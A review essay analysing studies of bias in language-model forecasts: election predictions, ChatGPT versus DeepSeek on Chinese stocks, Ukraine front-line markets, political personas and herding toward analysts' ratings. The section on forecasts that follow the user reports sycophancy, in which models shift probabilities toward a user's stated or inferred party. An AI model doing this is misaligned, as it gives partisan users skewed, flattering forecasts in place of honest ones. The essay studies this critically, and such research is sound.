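These results don't fit a fixed lean toward Democrats shared by all language models. Such a lean would have produced errors favoring Democrats in both 2024 and 2026, but the 2026 Senate forecasts erred toward Republicans. The comparison is imperfect because the models and methods changed between the two elections. Verasight's matching to the 2024 results could also have hidden a Democratic lean in GPT-6-sol. Individual models may still have their own leans, as the Korean simulation suggests.

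Skewed sources explain part of the 2026 result. The polls were 3.8 points too Republican, so a forecaster that trusted them completely would have leaned Republican even without a partisan bias of its own. Skewed polls can't explain the Harris ratings in the same way, because those ratings are compared against the polls. One-sided news or online commentary could explain them. Parikh and colleagues suggest that training data may overrepresent some media and online communities, but they didn't test this.

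If old information explains the lean, models should favour whichever party won last time when public opinion shifts. The Electoral College forecast leaned toward the Democrats, who had won in 2020. Verasight's personas, Wheeler's chatbots without their sources and the Kalshi agent all leaned toward the Republicans, who had won in 2024. Qwen3 is an exception because it did not lean toward the conservatives, who had won South Korea's previous presidential election. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes an analysis of 151,872 answers that seven AI services gave about 63 battleground races before the midterms. The analysis found that inaccurate and outdated information about candidates and voting was widespread, but it did not show that these errors favour a party.

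Old information explains the Harris ratings less well than any other result. On 23 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that 42% of voters would view Harris favourably and 51% unfavourably, and its response described this as a slight improvement on current polls. A model relying on polls like those would have rated Harris too low, yet the median prediction was about 60%. Either the models had little relevant information and guessed too high, or they had learned from text that was too favourable to Harris. The large differences between models are consistent with guessing, but guesses should sometimes be too low, and the average prediction was too high in all nine configurations. A lean learned from the training text is therefore the more likely explanation for those models and that candidate.

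## Do language models favour one country or one side in a war?

Two studies from 2026 found that ChatGPT was too optimistic about Chinese companies and that several American models leaned toward Russia on questions about territory in Ukraine. Both studies attribute these leanings to missing or one-sided sources rather than a bias toward the model maker's country. The evidence for this explanation is much stronger for the companies than for the war.

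### ChatGPT and DeepSeek on Chinese companies

Human investors tend to favour companies from their own country, which economists call home bias. Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, found the reverse in language models. They gave the American model ChatGPT 4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 the names and stock tickers of 4,978 companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges. Each model predicted each company's share price and earnings per share for 31 December 2024, about six months after the model's training data ended, and wrote a short description of the business.

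ChatGPT's price forecasts were 2.42 RMB (Chinese yuan) higher than DeepSeek's on average, or 12.5% of the average actual price. Its earnings forecasts were 0.40 RMB per share higher, or 68% of average actual earnings. Its descriptions were also more positive.

A comparison with actual prices suggests that the skew was mostly ChatGPT's. The average of all the price forecasts was 20.76 RMB, which implies averages of about 21.97 for ChatGPT and 19.55 for DeepSeek. The actual prices averaged 19.28, so ChatGPT's forecasts were about 2.7 RMB too high on average and DeepSeek's about 0.3 RMB too high.

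But that comparison depends heavily on one half-year. Shares rose by 12.9% in Shanghai and 17.6% in Shenzhen over those six months, according to Wang, Cao and Yi's (2026) slides for *When LLMs Go Abroad*. Both models would have been too optimistic if prices had stayed flat, while ChatGPT would have been right on average if prices had ended 14% higher than they did. In a discussion of that paper, Zhang (2026) asks for forecasts from other dates and from other American and Chinese models, to rule out luck.

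ChatGPT was also less accurate on individual companies, with price forecasts that missed by about 12% more than DeepSeek's. Foreign human analysts have a similar disadvantage. Zhang cites a study of 32 countries in which analysts living in a country forecast its companies' earnings more precisely than outsiders did. Cao and colleagues report that ChatGPT's errors on earnings were 68% larger than DeepSeek's, but this figure deserves little weight. It implies that DeepSeek missed by an average of 2.67 RMB per share, although the average company earned about 0.59 RMB per share and the average forecast was 0.97 RMB. A few extreme companies probably dominate the calculation.

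Both models made large price errors. Zhang calculates that DeepSeek's averaged 8.83 RMB, more than 40% of the average forecast. The prompt left out the current share price and told the models not to use online data, so each model had to recall the price before forecasting a change. A model that recalls an old, higher price will look optimistic even if it forecasts no change, though this can't explain ChatGPT's warmer descriptions. Giving both models the June price would have separated poor recall from optimism.

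### Is missing news the cause?

Cao and colleagues argue that ChatGPT had learned too little of the bad news about these companies. In the two years before the training data ended, the average company appeared in 26.9 articles in a database of Chinese financial media, but only 1.7 in a database of US media. For negative articles, the averages were 14.6 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues give the example of Hubei Wuchangyu, a company that China's securities regulator had criticised for improper accounting and misleading disclosure. Many Chinese articles covered the case, while a Google News search found one generic article that didn't mention it.

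If missing news is the cause, the gap between the models should shrink when ChatGPT has better information. The table shows ChatGPT's average forecast minus DeepSeek's under several conditions.

| | Price (RMB) | Earnings per share (RMB) |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | +2.42 | +0.40 |
| Companies also listed in the US | +1.68 | +0.18 |
| Prompt in Mandarin | +1.52 | +0.25 |
| Web search switched on | +0.53 | +0.10 |
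| Chinese news added to the prompt | −0.80 | +0.02 |
| 100 invented Chinese companies | −0.23 | +0.08 |

The gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero both when Chinese news was added and when the companies were invented. As the explanation predicts, the gap was smaller for companies with a US listing, which get more coverage in English.

The gap between the models also depended on whether the missing news was good or bad. ChatGPT's price forecasts were about 3 RMB higher than DeepSeek's when only Chinese media carried a company's bad news, and about 0.7 RMB lower when only Chinese media carried its good news. Cao and colleagues conclude that the skew can go in either direction, depending on what US media leave out. Their earnings results support a weaker version of this conclusion, since missing good news made ChatGPT's earnings forecasts less optimistic but still left them about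 0.30 RMB higher than DeepSeek's.

In the most direct test, Cao and colleagues added summaries of two years of Chinese news to both models' prompts. ChatGPT lowered its price forecasts by 3.2 RMB on average, which more than closed the gap. DeepSeek's forecasts hardly changed, and the researchers infer that it already had the information.

DeepSeek's forecasts, however, were surprisingly stable. Their average changed by 0.002 RMB, with a standard error of 0.002. When the researchers repeated the original prompt a week later, the two sets of answers had a correlation above 0.95. At exactly 0.95, ordinary variation between runs would give a standard error of about 0.07. DeepSeek may already have had the information in the summaries, but the result would be the same if it hadn't used them. The result for the descriptions is also unclear, because the remaining gap in tone is +0.01 in one analysis,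 while another implies −0.28. ChatGPT's large revision of its price and earnings forecasts is still good evidence that it lacked relevant information.

Models can forecast the share price of a company that doesn't exist, so their forecasts evidently don't need news about the company. Zhang finds this puzzling because it seems to conflict with the explanation. The two would be compatible if both models, when they have no information, fall back on the same general idea of what a Chinese company's shares cost. For a real company in trouble, ChatGPT's forecast would still be based on that general idea, while DeepSeek's would be lower because it takes the bad news into account.

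The two models' forecasts for 5,844 US companies did not differ significantly. Cao and colleagues expected this because there is plenty of English-language news about US companies, and both models have probably learned from it.

They also checked whether the skew had spread to people. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, US-based analysts' earnings forecasts for Chinese companies rose relative to those of China-based analysts, by 0.4% of the share price. The rise was larger where US media had missed bad news. The researchers found no significant change for US companies, but that estimate is so imprecise that a change several times larger would also fit the data. They also don't know which analysts used ChatGPT, so this is only weak evidence that the skew spread.

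### Forecasting the front line in Ukraine

In their study of the war in Ukraine, Khandoga and colleagues varied what the models read. They used 111 Polymarket markets that ran in 2025 and early 2026. Of these, 65 were about whether one side would control a particular place by a particular date, and 46 were about diplomacy. The models predicted each market's price up to seven days ahead.

In the simplest condition, Khandoga and colleagues gave the models only a description of the market and its recent prices. In the full English condition, they added a price chart, English-language news, a map of the front and comments by Polymarket traders. A further condition also included posts by Ukrainian military bloggers, Ukrainian defence news and the Ukrainian General Staff's reports. The table shows how many percentage points the forecasts for territorial markets were above the actual price seven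 days later. A higher number means the forecasts were more favourable to Russia.

| | Market data only | With English material | With Ukrainian sources too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.8 | +2.3 | +2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.0 | +3.4 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | +3.2 | +4.6 | +4.3 |
| Average | +2.0 | +3.4 | +3.2 |

The English material raised the forecasts by 1.4 points on average. The increase was statistically significant for Gemini Pro and GPT-5-mini but not for Flash (p = 0.066).

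The 2.0-point error with market data only is harder to interpret, because 62 of the 65 territorial markets resolved No, so their prices had to fall to zero. A model that gave the current price as its forecast for a week later would have been too high even if it favoured neither side. This may be why the error was close to zero for forecasts one to three days ahead and reached 2.0 points only at seven days. The 1.4-point increase doesn't have this problem, because the forecasts with and without English material are compared with the same later price.

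Khandoga and colleagues found that models given English news still favoured Russia by 3.4 points more than Polymarket's prices, which were themselves 3.5 points too favourable to Russia relative to outcomes. The models were therefore roughly seven points too favourable to Russia relative to outcomes. The paper describes the models' error as close to Polymarket's, but it measures the models against Polymarket's prices and Polymarket against outcomes.

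The evidence for the market's error is weaker than the reported p-value of below one in ten million suggests. The test treats 382 price readings as independent, although they come from only 65 markets. Counting each market as one observation lowers the t-statistic from 5.6 to about 2.3, which is only moderately strong evidence. Two or three more captures would have eliminated the error.

An accuracy score would have given little sign of the models' lean, because squared bias made up only 2–9% of their total squared error.

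### Were the upward pushes wrong because of the text?

Khandoga and colleagues' boldest claim is that English text is itself misleading when it pushes a forecast toward capture. These pushes were wrong 64–72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

But 50% is the wrong baseline for the error rate when most prices are falling. Suppose ten towns each have a 10% chance of capture, the market prices all ten correctly, and one town is captured the next week. One price rises to 100% and nine drop to zero. A model that had raised all ten forecasts from 10% to 11% would have moved in the wrong direction nine times out of ten, even though its forecasts were only one point too high. Random upward changes would have been wrong just as often. The right baseline is how often prices fell in these markets. If they fell about 70% of the time, the text had no special tendency to mislead.

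Neither of the researchers' two controls settles this. One is Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose training data included the period when the markets resolved. It was wrong on 72% of its upward pushes, about the same as Flash and GPT-5-mini. Khandoga and colleagues take this as evidence that the text caused the errors, not gaps in the models' training data. But falling prices would produce the same error rate in every model, whatever its training data covered. The English material also barely reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall accuracy. The model beat a forecast of "no change" by 10.4% without the material and by 9.4% with it.

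The other control is the diplomatic markets, where English material didn't make forecasts worse and slightly improved Flash's, which is evidence that the material isn't harmful on every subject. However, this comparison uses the size of the errors, not how often upward pushes were wrong. It would count against the falling-price explanation only if diplomatic prices fell just as often and upward pushes there were right more often.

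Falling prices could also explain why all three models beat the "no change" forecast when the researchers ignored every prediction of a rise. In markets where prices mostly fall, that rule would work well even if the models' predictions of a rise were no worse than anyone else's.

The 1.4-point increase could have causes other than one-sided reporting. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) found that giving models several news updates at once could cause them to predict rises that the news didn't justify. Karkar and Chopra found that recent news sometimes made forecasts worse because models gave too much weight to rumours and the latest events. Either problem could raise the forecasts even if the coverage were balanced.

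Khandoga and colleagues also counted phrases in the models' written reasoning. The phrase "if Russia succeeds" appeared 60 times, and "if Ukraine succeeds" never did. This is weak evidence of one-sided sources, because a question about whether Russia will capture a town naturally leads to reasoning about Russian success.

Researchers could test the increase against a proper baseline by giving the models equally long news reports about other wars, or reports on the same towns rewritten to describe both armies in the same terms. If only the original reports raised the forecasts, their wording would be the likely cause. Researchers could also compare the upward shifts in the forecasts with shifts of the same size assigned at random to the same markets.

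### Does adding sources remove the lean?

Adding local sources eliminated the gap between ChatGPT and DeepSeek on price and earnings for Chinese companies. For Ukraine, it lowered the forecasts of capture by only 0.2 points, from 3.4 to 3.2, which is about a seventh of the increase that the English material had caused.

One possible reason is that the Ukrainian sources were added to the English ones, whereas the company prompts contained only Chinese news. The English collection had 16,457 articles, most from US outlets and none from Ukrainian-language analysts. Adding the Ukrainian sources reversed more than half of the increase for Flash but only 4% of it for Gemini Pro, which had reacted most strongly to the English material.

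Even a larger reduction wouldn't have shown that the forecasts had become fairer, because all 16 added Telegram channels were Ukrainian by design. One side's military commentators might lower a forecast of the other side's success whether or not it was too high. The reduction was in the right direction here because few towns fell. The Ukrainian sources also increased Flash's and Gemini Pro's errors on diplomatic questions by nearly 6%, so adding sources from one side is not a safe general remedy.

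More text doesn't guarantee better judgement about the sources, either. About half of the forecasts cited the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank that publishes detailed reports on the front. Those forecasts got the direction of the price right 51% of the time, compared with 62% for the rest. The institute's reports may have misled the models, or the models may have cited them more often on harder questions.

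For companies, web search reduced ChatGPT's extra optimism about prices by 78%. It is more practical than prepared news summaries but less effective. Cao and colleagues suggest this is because search results are less relevant than a curated set of articles about the company.

### What would loyalty look like?

The company study is a reasonable test of whether models favour their own country, because it used one model from each of the two countries. All four models in the Ukraine study came from Google or OpenAI, so it isn't a reasonable test of this and can't show how a Russian or Ukrainian model would have forecast the same markets.

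A loyal model would be more favourable to its own country than a foreign model is. For companies, this means that the following quantity should be positive:

(ChatGPT − DeepSeek, on US companies) − (ChatGPT − DeepSeek, on Chinese companies)

This is a difference-in-differences, so a model's general optimism about companies cancels out. In Cao and colleagues' data, the gap was close to zero for US companies and clearly positive for Chinese ones, so the result is negative, the opposite of what loyalty would produce. The calculation also partly answers an objection by Zhang, who points out that home bias normally means the same investor treats domestic and foreign companies differently.

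Missing news could still be hiding some loyalty. Chinese financial media carried more bad news than good about Chinese companies, so learning from them could make DeepSeek more pessimistic about those companies even if it had a slight preference for China. Chinese media would presumably be more favourable to China on Taiwan or a trade dispute. A model that learned from them would then look loyal because of the news it had learned from, just as DeepSeek looked disloyal about companies.

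Researchers can separate loyalty from missing news by giving models from both countries the same documents. If each model still favours its maker's country, missing news is a poor explanation. The test with added Chinese news came close to this, and DeepSeek's price forecasts were 0.80 RMB higher than ChatGPT's, with a standard error of 0.77. This result is compatible with no loyalty, but also with a preference for Chinese companies worth 2 RMB a share.

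Studies that ask models to judge countries instead of forecasting events have found stronger signs of loyalty. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, described incidents between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and asked models which country had acted more justifiably. They tested seven small models before and after post-training, the training that turns a text-predicting model into an assistant. In six of the seven, post-training shifted the answers toward the maker's country or region, though a split that uneven could easily be chance (p = 0.125).

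Only one Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, ended up clearly favouring China, with average odds of about 18 to 1. It also favoured Zhaodong, an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, so facts about China can't fully explain the preference. But when Qwen could explain its reasoning before answering, as forecasting prompts usually allow, the odds fell to about 2.3 to 1. Because the preference depends so much on the format, it might have little effect on a forecast.

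Developers could also explicitly instruct a model to favour a country. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) describes how researchers got a later model, Qwen3, to list its guidelines for questions about China's reputation. These included being "positive and constructive", while the guideline for other countries was to be neutral. Models can make up such guidelines when pressed, so the list suggests, but doesn't prove, that Qwen3 was given these instructions.

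Other studies of judgments don't fit simple loyalty:

- In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026), models voted on United Nations resolutions. DeepSeek's votes on modern resolutions were closer to those of France and Britain than to China's.
- *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) reports a test in which four models, including Qwen, ranked China below an unbiased baseline on almost every topic.
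- Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, found that GPT-5, Claude and Gemini rated the same policies lower when China or Russia supported them. DeepSeek was the main exception when it gave only a number, but it marked those policies down too when it had to justify its rating.

These results concern approval rather than forecasts. In a forecasting test, a Chinese model's bias towards China could also appear as missing answers. In *Echoes of Power*, Pacheco, Cavalini and Comarela (2025) put 50 geopolitical questions to ChatGPT and DeepSeek through their websites. ChatGPT answered all of them, while DeepSeek refused six, including one on whether Taiwan belongs to China. DeepSeek often began an answer before the website replaced it with a refusal. A forecasting test could therefore lose answers to the questions where bias matters most, though using the model without the website might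 avoid this.

### American and Chinese models on the same war

Models from both countries have forecast the same war. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked five models for probabilities on 42 questions about the war between Iran, Israel and the United States that began in February 2026. The questions covered 11 moments in the first days of the crisis, and the models saw only news published before each moment. Because every model got the same articles, differences in the news supplied can't explain differences between their forecasts.

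The researchers scored each model as one minus its average absolute error, so higher is better:

| Model | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | China | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | US | 0.75 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | US | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | US | 0.63 |

The scores don't divide by country, but they couldn't show whether a model favours one side, because absolute errors don't record whether a forecast was too high or too low. Overconfident forecasts can also score better than accurate ones. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% gets an expected score of 0.58, while a forecast of 100% gets 0.70. GPT-5.4's low score may therefore reflect more cautious forecasts rather than worse judgement.

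The individual forecasts could provide a better test. Researchers would first code each question by whether "yes" favours Iran or its opponents, then check whether the Chinese models gave Iran better chances than the American models did. They wouldn't need to know the outcomes, because the test compares the models' forecasts with each other. Many of the 42 questions would be unusable, since airspace closures and higher gas prices favour neither side. China also wasn't fighting in this war, so a difference would show at most a bias towards a friendly country. Asking about tariffs or Taiwan, and giving every model the same documents, would test more directly for bias towards the maker's own country.

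## Does giving a model a political identity change its forecasts?

Giving a model a persona can change its forecasts, but researchers have barely tested political personas. They can easily give a model a Republican or Democratic identity in the prompt and keep everything else the same, so any systematic difference between the forecasts comes from the identity. They can't switch a human analyst's party and have them judge the same company again, so studies of analysts rely on changes of president. The most informative persona experiment used career histories instead of political identities.

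A prompt can also contain a political identity without assigning it to the model. In a question about next year's inflation, the prompt might give the model a persona ("You are a Republican"), the user might mention being a Republican, or the prompt might put a party label on the material by attributing a statement about prices to a Republican senator. A persona invites a partisan answer, and a label may be useful evidence about the material. A user who mentions a party has not asked for a partisan answer, and the correct probability is the same for every user.

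### Republican and Democratic personas

The only direct test of partisan personas on an economic forecast is a small pilot by Zarifhonarvar (2025), in *Generating Inflation Expectations with Large Language Models*. The pilot collected 200 answers about future US inflation, 40 from each of five prompts. One prompt had no persona, and the others used a Republican, a Democrat, a Texan and a Californian. The Republican persona gave the highest point forecasts. Zarifhonarvar notes that this happened with a Democratic president in office, and that household surveys show the same partisan gap.

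The pilot compares its results with people only indirectly, using Texas and California in place of the two parties. In the first nine months of 2023, the median Texan in a Federal Reserve survey expected 5.5% inflation over the next year, and the median Californian expected 4.5%, but the two states differ in much besides politics. The reported result also covers only a Democratic presidency, so it doesn't show whether the persona expects high inflation because a Democrat is president or would expect it under any president. Changing the president named in the prompt would test this.

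The gap was also less visible when the models assigned probabilities to ranges of inflation instead of giving a single figure. The pilot is therefore weaker evidence about probability forecasts than about point forecasts.

Adding a persona can change a model's forecast even if the persona has no politics. In another of Zarifhonarvar's pilots, forecasts of inflation over the next year averaged 4.6% with personas that had only an ordinary person's age, income and similar traits, compared with 3.7% without a persona. A Republican persona's forecasts should therefore be compared with a Democratic persona's, not with the model's forecasts without a persona.

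The two biographies should also be equally detailed. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) reports that simulated voters moved further left as a model wrote more of their biographies, until every state voted Democratic in the simulated 2024 presidential election. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also shifted left. If one party's personas had longer biographies, this shift could be mistaken for an effect of party.

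### Thousands of economists, one forecast

Expert personas made almost no difference in a much larger experiment. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had GPT-4o answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters, from 2013 to 2025. They used 2,368 personas with a background in economics. Each prompt contained a persona, the bank's latest press release and current economic data. For comparison, they ran the same prompt without a persona 100 times per round.

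Personas changed the typical error by 0.01 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). GPT-4o's median forecast was about as accurate as the human panel's, but the personas disagreed with each other far less than the humans. Forecasts of the following year's growth had a standard deviation of 0.05 points among personas and 0.26 among humans. On most questions, at least half of the personas typically gave the same number.

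Iadisernia and Camassa's study shows that neutral professional biographies have little effect, but it didn't test partisan ones, so it doesn't contradict the partisan pilot. They had removed opinionated personas in advance, including one who believed that the central bank's manipulation of financial markets was a major obstacle to growth. A persona like that might well have given a different forecast.

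Memorization may also explain some of the agreement. GPT-4o's training data covered most of the period, and forecasts based on the same memorized outcome will match whatever the persona. Memorization can also make a model look more accurate. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, found that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts compared well with standard benchmarks when the prompt used a past date as the present, but were largely inaccurate and out of date when made in real time.

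Even the finding that personas don't improve accuracy may not be general. Iadisernia and Camassa note that Hansen and colleagues built personas from the backgrounds of real participants in the equivalent US survey and got less accurate forecasts without the personas.

### Economists who remembered the 1970s

An identity can change a forecast a lot when it comes with beliefs about the thing being forecast. In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Stevanović (2026) asked Claude and ChatGPT to adopt personas and forecast US inflation in 2021, when it rose far more than most forecasters expected. One persona was an economist who had worked through the high inflation of the 1970s. Another had started work in the mid-2000s, after two decades of low inflation. Both received the same instructions and data. The table shows their average forecasts for the whole of 2021.

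| Data available in | Experienced economist | Young economist | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 3.87% | 2.42% | 1.45 points |
| April 2021 | 5.33% | 3.63% | 1.70 points |
| October 2021 | 6.08% | 5.70% | 0.38 points |

Actual inflation was 6.93% by the same measure. Both models produced the gap, and forecasts from a neutral persona with no career history fell between those of the other two personas every time.

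The models' explanations show how an identity can change the interpretation of the same facts. The experienced economist saw rapid growth in the money supply as a strong warning of inflation and expected supply disruptions to have lasting effects. The young economist dismissed the money growth as noise, because it hadn't led to inflation after 2008, and expected the disruptions to pass. A party identity could have a similar effect if it came with beliefs about taxes or tariffs, much as beliefs about tax cuts seem to explain the partisan gap among professional economists.

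Both models had been trained on text that revealed what happened in 2021. Stevanović argues that the gap between the two economists' forecasts is still valid, because any knowledge of the outcome that raises both forecasts equally cancels out. But the experienced economist's prompt may have triggered more recall than the young economist's, because it mentioned the oil embargo and stagflation of the 1970s, which also appear in much of the later commentary on 2021. Even equal recall might not cancel out. In Zhang and Stadie's equation for contamination, memory pulls each forecast part of the way towards the outcome, which would make the gap too small.

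Stevanović replies to the first concern that the gap narrowed over the year, which differences in recall would not easily explain. But the gap narrowed because by October both personas had the figures for the first nine months and could disagree only about the last three. For those months, the experienced economist forecast 5.5% on average and the young one 4.0%. That gap of 1.5 points is about as large as January's, and averaging it over twelve months shrinks it to 0.38. The experiment is still good evidence that a persona can move a forecast, but it can't show how much of the movement came from memory.

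The experienced economist did better because 2021 resembled the 1970s. The young economist would probably have done better in a year when a supply shock faded quickly.

The same identity can have different effects in different settings. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Same Claim, Different Judgment*, asked 22 models whether financial claims were true, first without context and then in scenarios that specified a role and an ethnicity or faith. The same ethnicity or faith could improve a model's score in one role and worsen it in another. Only 23 of the 144 claims were true, so some of these reversals may be noise. If they are real, the effect of "a Republican" on a model's forecasts wouldn't necessarily predict the effect of "a Republican fund manager".

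### Party names on identical statements

Older evidence shows that party labels can change how models interpret a text. In a 2024 experiment described in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, four models judged 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". Each statement was shown with no party named and with each of four parties named as its source. Naming the Greens made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and naming the far-right Freedom Party made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. The names of the centre-left and centre-right parties also affected the models' labels, whereas human coders in the original experiment had reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party.

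These changes aren't necessarily mistakes. "Modern and objective" is vague, so knowing which party wrote it helps a reader guess what it means. Labels can be informative in forecasting too, since a poll released by a candidate's own campaign deserves more suspicion than an independent one. A fair label swap has to rule out such clues.

### Forecasts that follow the user

Models often shift their answers towards a user's views, which is called sycophancy. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) attributes it to training on human ratings, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. It also cites a finding that several rounds of argument produce two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question.

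*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates users who state an opinion from users who state only an identity. "I think the Democrats will win" shows which forecast would agree with the user, but if the user says only "I'm a Democrat", the model has to infer it. Policy opinions are fairly easy to infer from identity, but forecasts are harder. Many Democrats may expect their party to lose, so a sycophantic model could raise or lower its forecast of the party's chances.

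Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence on election questions in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. They gathered the daily answers that Parikh and colleagues used to study the candidates' popularity. Some versions of the prompt added a phrase such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic", and every model they analysed changed its answers to some extent in response to these phrases. Gemini models were the most sensitive, followed by Claude and then GPT models.

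This analysis measures how much the answers changed, but not whether they moved towards the user's party. Abboud and colleagues measured direction in a test of sycophancy about international conflicts. They changed only the user's nationality and classified each pair of answers as shifting towards the user's country, shifting away from it, differing in some other way, or not differing. For forecasts, subtracting one probability from the other would be enough to show the direction.

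Cen and colleagues also asked about the election result, so others could try this calculation on the public data. It might not work well, because many models refused to predict the winner. The researchers also worked out the predictions implied by answers about exit polls, and the same model could favour Harris on one question and Trump on another. The calculation would have to separate any effect of the user's party from that inconsistency.

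Leaving the user's party out of the prompt may not remove the problem. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models adjusted their answers to the asker's party, whether the asker stated it or the model inferred it. One test asked the model which answer the asker wanted to hear, then asked for its own. The same pair of questions could show whether a model's forecasts follow its guess about what the user hopes for. The wording of a question may also reveal the user's politics, so *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tests politically contested terms alongside user biographies.

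### Imitation or the model's own lean?

The prompt "You are a Republican" instructs a model to answer as Republicans do. A model trained on text showing that Republicans expected high inflation under President Biden can do so by giving a high forecast. This is enough to explain Zarifhonarvar's result, so the result doesn't show that the model's ordinary forecasts lean towards either party.

Comparing a model's ordinary forecast with its persona forecasts isn't enough to show whether the ordinary forecast has a partisan skew. Suppose the Republican persona forecasts 4% inflation, while the Democratic persona and the model without a persona both forecast 3%. The model would seem to lean Democratic by default, but if the evidence supports 3%, its ordinary forecast has no skew and the Democratic persona happens to be right.

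Experiments on motivated reasoning (interpreting evidence to support a conclusion one already favours) provide some evidence that partisanship comes from the persona. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four political experiments on ten models without personas. In one of the original studies, people who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position on an energy law. None of the models closely reproduced the human pattern across the four studies. This is unsurprising for the energy law, since a model without a persona has no party affiliation to justify. Seven of the ten models also left too many questions unanswered in at least one study.

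The evidence on models with personas is mixed. Pate and colleagues added demographic personas in one study, about fracking and carbon nanotubes, and the models still didn't respond as people had. They contrast this with work by Dash and colleagues, who found human-like motivated reasoning in models with personas. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that left-wing and right-wing personas made models more polarised in which political messages they said they would support. But supporting a message is different from expecting it to come true, so none of this shows how a model with a partisan persona would forecast.

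A persona's forecast can still mislead users when the model is only imitating people with that identity. Someone who asks a "conservative analyst" persona for the chance of a recession may treat the answer as a probability rather than a description of what conservatives expect. If two political identities produce different figures from the same evidence, at least one gives the user a worse forecast, whatever the reason for the difference.

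Sycophancy could make such errors hard to find. Suppose a model gives the Democratic candidate a 55% chance in an even race when the user is a Democrat and 45% when the user is a Republican. With equal numbers of each, the average error is zero, and a test that doesn't mention the user's party might produce the correct 50%. Yet every partisan user would get a forecast five points too favourable to their own side, which would worsen the Brier score as much as a fixed five-point skew.

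## Do language models herd toward other people's forecasts?

Language models often adopt an analyst's rating when shown one, even if the rating is false. When shown a market price, they tend to make the opposite error and stray too far from it. In both cases, the forecast still partly reflects the rating or price, including any lean in it.

### Bold and cautious analysts

Financial analysts publish their forecasts one after another, so each can see what the others expect. In *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, Clement and Tse (2005) classified an earnings forecast as bold if it was above both the analyst's previous forecast and the consensus, or below both, and as herding otherwise. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate before, had more experience, worked for a large brokerage or followed few industries. Bold forecasts were more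 accurate than herding ones.

Career incentives could explain the pattern. Being wrong is easier to excuse when everyone else was wrong too. An analyst who is wrong alone may lose the job, and novices have no record to protect them. Another possible explanation is that good analysts have more information of their own, and so more reason to depart from the consensus. In *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?*, Cohn and Juergens (2014) estimated that an analyst revises upward by 0.21 to 0.36 cents when another analyst's forecast is a cent higher. They found no support for career concerns as the cause. Some tests even show analysts exaggerating their differences from the consensus.

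A language model could have learned to herd from analysts' writing, or from post-training that rewards agreeable answers, even though it doesn't face the career risks that can lead analysts to herd.

### When is following the crowd a mistake?

Other people's forecasts contain information, so a good forecaster should usually move toward them. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds on a candidate, then finds local evidence that is three times as likely if she wins as if she loses. That makes the odds 3 to 1, or 75%. The market price is 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the traders relied on separate evidence, multiplying the two odds gives 3 to 4, or 43%. Moving from 75% to 43% is then sensible updating, while going further, to 25%, is herding. But if the traders already knew about the local evidence, the right forecast is 20%.

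Nobody can usually tell how much the traders knew, but outcomes can show whether a model gave the price too much weight. The test fits a line to many resolved questions:

outcome − price = slope × (forecast − price) + luck

Suppose the market price is 60%, the model forecasts 64%, and 68% of such questions resolve Yes. The model moved four points from the price when its information justified eight, so the slope is 8 ÷ 4 = 2. A slope above 1 means the model stayed too close to the market. If the model had forecast 80% and 66% had resolved Yes, the slope would be 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3, which is below 1 because the model moved too far from the market.

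Random variation in a model's answers can hide herding in this test. Suppose a model's information typically justifies moving eight points from the price, but the model moves only four, so the slope should be 2. If its answers also vary at random by about four points, the slope falls to 1 and the model looks ideal. Variation of this size is realistic. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports that repeated forecasts by an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro had a standard deviation of 9.4 points on market questions, or 3.0 points when the agent kept a running summary of its beliefs. Averaging several runs before fitting the line reduces the problem.

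Strong herding is also hard to detect because it leaves little disagreement to study. If a model typically differs from the price by two points, distinguishing a slope of 2 from a slope of 1 takes about 4,900 independent questions with near-even odds. If the model repeats the price exactly, the slope can't be estimated.

Tests of human herding have similar problems. *Assessing the Evidence of Macro-Forecaster Herding* (2014) applied several tests to economists' forecasts of inflation and growth and got conflicting results. Reporting errors and other individual quirks could explain the conflict even if no forecaster imitated another. A more direct approach, which is easy to use with language models, is to control what forecasters see. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* does this by randomising the information given to people who forecast company earnings.

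### True and false analyst ratings

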